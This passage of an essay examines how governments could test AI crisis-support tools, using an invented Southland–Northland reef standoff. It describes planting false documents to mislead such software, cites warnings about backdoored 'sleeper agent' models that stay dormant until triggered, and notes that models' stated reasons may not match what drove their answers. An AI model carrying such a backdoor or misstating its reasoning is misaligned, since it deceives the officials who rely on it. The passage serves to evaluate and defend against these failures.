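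The feedback argument is therefore plausible as a warning, but no case between states has been confirmed. Modern software could make such a loop more dangerous by speeding it up. RYAN's reports took days or weeks to circulate, whereas two automated systems could react to each other several times in a night, before anyone like Perroots had looked at the data. But programmers could design the software to weaken the loop. If Southland's system recorded which of Northland's moves had followed Southland's own alerts, its analysts could give those moves less weight as evidence of a planned attack.

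### Advice that disagrees

RYAN also suggests that good machine advice might help because software has no career to protect. The ELN's participants said that objecting becomes socially harder once a group has a provisional consensus, and that people tend to follow whoever speaks with most confidence. A program can produce the strongest case against the frigate every time, without a junior official having to contradict the defence minister. Such a program would not have been enough for the KGB, though, because if it had been given only RYAN's reports, it would have had the same distorted evidence as Moscow.

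Some experiments, though none in governments, suggest that people use AI advice better when they are prompted to question it. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues reported in 2024 that groups could make better use of an AI's recommendations when a language model argued against them. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the interface made them think first, for instance by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. Participants liked these interfaces least, so a busy ministry might well switch such features off.

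AI advice may widen the options each official considers while narrowing the range across a whole government. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that when writers received story ideas from an AI, readers rated their stories as more creative, but the stories were more alike. If six Southland ministries each ask the same language model for unconventional ways to supply the garrison, every minister may learn something new, but the cabinet may end up with six versions of the same plan. It could reduce this risk by having some ministries draw up their options before they consult the model.

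## How such systems can be tested and what each test supports

If a vendor tells Southland's cabinet that its crisis software has passed every test, the ministers should ask what use the vendor tested it for. The US Department of Defense instruction *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world for a specific intended use. Verification separately checks that the software does what its designers meant it to do. A simulated president could pass verification by following his profile exactly, even if the profile described the real president wrongly.

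### The record of campaign models

Armed forces were using software to simulate whole military campaigns decades before language models existed. Probasco and colleagues, citing a 2022 literature review by Minguela-Castro, Heradio and Cerrada, say that few such models were ever adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. A campaign model is harder to check than a missile model because engineers can fire test missiles, but nobody can fight a campaign again.

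Testers can compare a model with a past campaign if somebody kept good enough records. Between 1987 and 1990, about 16 people compiled a database of the Battle of the Bulge for the US Army. It gives the daily strength, equipment, losses, ammunition and fuel of 36 American and British divisions and 32 German divisions and brigades. Bauman (1997) used the database to compare the real battle with a simulation by a version of the army's Concepts Evaluation Model.

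The Dupuy Institute's *Modeling, Simulation & Wargaming* counts the army's test of this model among the few real validations, but criticises the army for using the database only for a casual check that ignored the details of its models. No one has used a second database, on the Battle of Kursk, to validate a model. The institute builds such databases, so it has an interest in more validation, but its complaint is not new. In 1975, John Stockfisch of the research organisation RAND urged the Pentagon to move talent from building models to gathering evidence, according to the institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017).

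The Bulge data did expose a problem with Frederick Lanchester's equations for combat losses. During the First World War, Lanchester, an engineer, proposed that in modern combat each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemy soldiers. Under this "square law", doubling an army's size quadruples its fighting strength. His "linear law" makes losses proportional to the two sides' numbers multiplied together. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* found that neither law fitted the data, contrary to earlier results, and derived a new form of the equations. Because the new form was derived from this campaign, it would need a test on other battles.

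The Dupuy Institute's *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (2017) counts a combat model as validated only if it consistently reproduces who won past battles, how many soldiers each side lost and how fast the attackers advanced. Political models can't easily meet a similar standard, because a president's decision whether to attack provides only one case, while a month-long battle provides figures for dozens of divisions every day.

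### Sealed forecasts

To test a forecasting system, evaluators fix its version and write down each question, its deadline and the source that will settle it. An outside body then stores the forecasts until the deadlines pass. Outcomes can't leak into the forecasts, as they can in backtests, and the developers can't quietly drop the questions that went badly.

Evaluators should score each type of question separately. Suppose a system gives a 70% chance to each of 50 oil market events and 50 military events, and 42 of the oil events and 28 of the military events happen. Since 70 of the 100 events happened, the system looks perfectly calibrated overall. But its 70% forecasts came true 84% of the time for oil and only 56% of the time for military events.

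Separate scoring requires many more questions. If the system gives 20 military events a 10% chance each and two of them happen, the result fits the forecasts exactly. But if the true chance were 20%, two or fewer would still happen about 21% of the time.

A forecast can also change the outcome it is tested against. Suppose the system gives a 60% chance that Northland will fire on the garrison, so Southland evacuates the garrison and Northland doesn't fire. The forecast scores poorly, although the warning may have been right. Evaluators can avoid this by hiding test forecasts from anybody who could act on them, but no government would want to ignore a credible warning of war. Evaluators could instead test the system on disputes between other countries, where Southland has little influence.

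A good record in such a test supports using the system for similar questions, but not for conditional ones, such as what Northland will do if Southland sends a frigate. Evaluators could include conditional questions, but they can score this one only if Southland sends the ship. Southland will probably send frigates mostly when the risk looks low, so the test would contain few dangerous cases.

### Testing a simulated leader

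Experts can assess a simulated president in a blind test. They read unlabelled accounts of decisions and rate how convincing each one is as the president's. Some of the decisions come from the simulated president, some from a human expert playing him, and some from the same language model with another leader's profile. If the experts find the other leader's decisions just as convincing as the simulated president's, the president's profile has added nothing that they can recognise.

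High ratings show that the simulation behaves as experts expect, but not that it is accurate. Raters who, like French intelligence in early 2022, doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine would probably have given low marks to a simulated Vladimir Putin who invaded. The Dupuy Institute asks why anyone would use a combat model instead of consulting an expert if the expert's approval can replace validation, and the same question applies to political simulations.

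To measure accuracy, evaluators can use real decisions that the leader made after the language model's training ended, as long as they block its access to later news. They also need a simple baseline, because most leaders carry on with the same policy most of the time. In this invented test of 50 decisions, the baseline always predicts "no change":

| Method | Correct when he kept his policy (40 decisions) | Correct when he changed it (10 decisions) | Total correct |
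|---|---|---|---|
| "No change" | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Simulated president | 37 | 5 | 42 |

The simulation was right where the baseline was wrong five times, and the reverse happened three times. Eight coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 73% of the time, so the two-point lead means little. The five changes the simulation correctly predicted are more interesting, because the baseline never predicts change. Five of its eight predictions of change were correct, so an analyst might reasonably treat such a prediction as a reason to look again at what the president is planning. A test on routine decisions can't show whether the simulation would predict his behaviour in a war.

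### Rerunning a ranking

Evaluators can't score a ranking against outcomes in the same way, because Southland will carry out only one option. They can rerun the ranking with different inputs to find out what it depends on. It should change when the ministers' weights change enough, and stay the same when somebody rewords or translates the prompt.

Suppose they try five weights for coercion from 0.3 to 0.7, and run each weight with four wordings, two languages and three language models. That makes 24 runs per weight and 120 in all. On the scores Southland's analysts gave earlier, the frigate should rank above the joint patrol only when the weight is above 0.53:

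| Weight on coercion | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that should put the frigate first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Runs that do (invented) | 9 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 15 |

In this case, the ministers' weights had little effect on the language models' rankings, so the evaluators can look for what did affect them. If one model ranked the frigate first in 35 of its 40 runs and the other two did so in only 25 of their combined 80, the choice of vendor affected the ranking more than the cabinet's priorities did.

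Software can run such checks quickly, but wargame designers often omit comparable ones. League and Dawson write that most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed had not adequately measured statistical significance or run enough control games. Even a ranking that passes depends on someone's estimates of how much pressure a frigate would apply and how the allies would react. The reruns can't correct those estimates or reveal an option that nobody listed.

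### Planted falsehoods and refusals

A test team should try to deceive the software, whatever its purpose. The team can prepare 60 pairs of cases that are identical except that one case in each pair includes a false document, then count how often that document changes the output. The team should also include some true but surprising reports, because a system that rejects everything unusual would reject the false documents but also miss a real attack. The officials who read the output should take part too, since they may catch an error that the software misses, or introduce one.

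If none of the 60 falsehoods works, the true failure rate could still be nearly 5%. That estimate applies only to lies like those in the test, and Northland would look for a different kind. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn of "sleeper agents", models that somebody has tampered with so that they behave normally until a trigger appears. They cite research suggesting that this behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including deliberate attempts to provoke it.

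The system also needs a rule for when to give no answer. It might decline if it has fewer than 20 comparable cases, if its methods give estimates more than 30 percentage points apart, or if it can't trace a crucial report to its origin. Evaluators can test the rule by recording the answers it holds back. Suppose the system would get 75 of 100 questions right without the rule. With the rule, it answers 60 and gets 54 right, or 90%. Of the 40 it holds back, only 21 are right, so the rule is withholding the less reliable answers.

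But if those 40 questions include every one about military action, the cabinet can't infer anything about the reef from the 90% figure. The rule also can't detect a change that doesn't appear in the inputs, such as a secret firing order. Ministers may take "no answer" to mean "no danger", so the system should list the missing information and name the official who should deal with the question.

### Planners who came to trust a simulation

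Officials may start to rely on a simulation without any of these tests. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with five members of a university's emergency team. In the first simulation, 100 simulated students discussed a lockdown announcement online. The team members doubted it, partly because they couldn't see real students' private chats and so had nothing to compare it with.

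The researchers switched to simulating an evacuation of the stadium during graduation, which the planners watch every year. A language model determined what each simulated person did and wrote, and fixed rules controlled how they moved. By late April 2025, the simulation had 3,000 agents and a realistic stadium. The planners were confident enough in it to use recordings of it to train the volunteers who direct the crowd.

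In May the researchers watched the real ceremony. The simulation had left out family and friends, who made up more than half the crowd, and the worst congestion formed where graduates went to meet them. The researchers rebuilt the simulation with nearly 13,000 agents, including families. In June three planners judged that the new version matched an ordinary graduation, and one said it reproduced the 20 minutes the real crowd took to leave.

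They then tested hypothetical emergencies. Opening an unused exit cut the time needed to evacuate 80% of the crowd by 23%, while moving the volunteers made little difference. The university began reviewing whether opening the exit was feasible. It also adopted proposals on how volunteers should guide people during a localised threat and on separate procedures for different emergencies.

The planners' trust was only loosely related to accuracy. They rejected a simulation they couldn't check. Comparing the next one with a real event revealed a large error, which the researchers fixed. But the planners had already used the flawed version for training, so their trust rose before anyone had measured its accuracy.

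The later match is also weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers redesigned the simulation after watching the May ceremony, and the planners then judged it largely by the same ceremony. The time a calm crowd takes to leave depends heavily on exits and walking speeds, which the fixed rules handle. The match is therefore little evidence that the language model simulates frightened people realistically.

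Suppose the planners start with a 50% belief that the simulation gets emergencies right. If it does, it has a 90% chance of matching a calm exit, and if it doesn't, it has an 80% chance. A match should raise their belief only to 53%. A surprise drill would be more informative. If a bad simulation had only a 20% chance of matching the drill, and a good one still had a 90% chance, a match would raise their belief to 82%.

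No emergency happened during the study, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether the changes made anyone safer. They report that the planners mainly asked whether the simulation could justify a change in training, staffing or messages. Li and colleagues list national security strategy among the fields that often lack a stable, observable baseline. Southland could check a simulation of Northland's routine patrols against real ones, but standoffs don't happen regularly enough for it to check its simulated president the same way.

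### Proposed and official safeguards

CSET's 2025 proposals are mostly about the people who use the software. Commanders would authorise a system for particular times, places and contexts. Operators would receive thorough training, with examinations for those involved in lethal operations, and units would need regular certification. Each unit would have a responsible AI officer to record errors and harm.

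Repeated certification is useful because an organisation can change how it uses a system without changing the software. Probasco and colleagues cite reporting that Israel's Lavender and Gospel targeting systems had extensive human oversight before October 2023 and far less afterwards. A test of the earlier arrangement would not have covered the later one. Probasco and colleagues also want armed forces to publish some incident reports. If this became normal, a government might find it easier to explain that a software failure was not an attack.

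Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, doesn't cover decision-support systems. They propose extending it so that one named person is accountable for each engagement in which AI suggests targets or recommends lethal force. People would also have to review every suggested target. Their other proposals include legal reviews, purchasing standards, more money for testing, and readable records of each model's reasoning. Such records would help investigators, but Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

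Even if the US weapons directive leaves out decision-support software, a Department of Defense instruction requires verification and validation of any model or simulation that supports the department's decisions. An official must also accredit the model for a specific use, and the records must identify its version, its data sources and their dates, and its known limitations. A language model playing a foreign president seems to fit the instruction's broad definition of a model. However, the instruction sets no minimum accuracy. It makes the Defense Intelligence Agency the final authority on how models represent foreign forces and capabilities, but doesn't mention foreign leaders' intentions. It also doesn't bind the CIA, which is outside the department.

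Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It makes senior officials responsible for AI risks and requires checks throughout a system's life. Under the Treasury's Aqua Book, which covers analysis across the British government, quality assurance should be in proportion to what is at stake. In 2021 NATO's members agreed principles under which AI applications should have well-defined uses and be tested for those uses. In its revised 2024 strategy, NATO called for a shared system of testing.

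Tying tests to a stated use is sensible, but it does not prevent a system from being used for something else. A ministry can approve a simulated president for "exploration", which requires very little accuracy, and a minister can still present its output to cabinet as a forecast.

### The reef

Southland's garrison has food for three weeks. Its analysts can rerun a ranking or plant false documents within days, but a useful record of sealed forecasts may take a year or more to build. They would have to start that test long before Northland's ships arrived. Suppose they did, and the tests gave these results:

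| Output | Test result | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|
| A 15% chance of shooting within two weeks | Of 60 sealed military forecasts between 10% and 20%, six came true | Inform the analysts' own forecast |
| The simulated president offers to deliver the food if Southland asks permission | The simulation scored 42 out of 50, against 40 for "no change" | Generate a question |
| The simulated president attacks in 18 of 40 runs | The same score, and the attack rate changed with the prompt | Generate questions from the transcripts, but ignore the rate |
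| The frigate ranks first | The choice of language model mattered more than the ministers' weights | Decide nothing |

Of these outputs, only the forecast has a record that supports using its number, though that record is limited. Six of the 60 events to which the system gave similar odds actually happened, a rate of 10% with a 95% interval from about 5% to 20%. Probasco and colleagues recommend describing how often similar signs preceded an event instead of giving only a probability, so the analysts could report the count of six in 60. They should add how many of the 60 involved shooting, and then adjust the estimate for what their own intelligence shows.

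This estimate could justify moving a hospital ship closer, but the cabinet can't use it to choose between the frigate and talks. On the values the cabinet used at the start of the crisis, the frigate is the better choice only if the chance that Northland fires on it is below 15%, and the estimate's interval includes values above and below that. The forecast also isn't specific to the frigate.

Southland's foreign ministry can ask through a neutral embassy whether Northland would consider delivering the food, and a refusal would do little harm. The analysts can also read the 18 runs that ended in an attack. If most of the attacks came after the simulated president learned that the garrison was running out of food, the intelligence service should find out whether the real president knows how much food is left. The cabinet's papers should not include the 45% figure.

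Suppose the test with planted falsehoods also found that the software changed its summary in two of 60 cases, both involving captured memos. Analysts should then read captured memos themselves. Suppose also that a minister asks the system whether Northland would fire on the frigate, and it gives no answer because it has only two comparable cases. The cabinet still needs an estimate, so the head of intelligence has to make one, sign it and explain to the ministers how he reached it.
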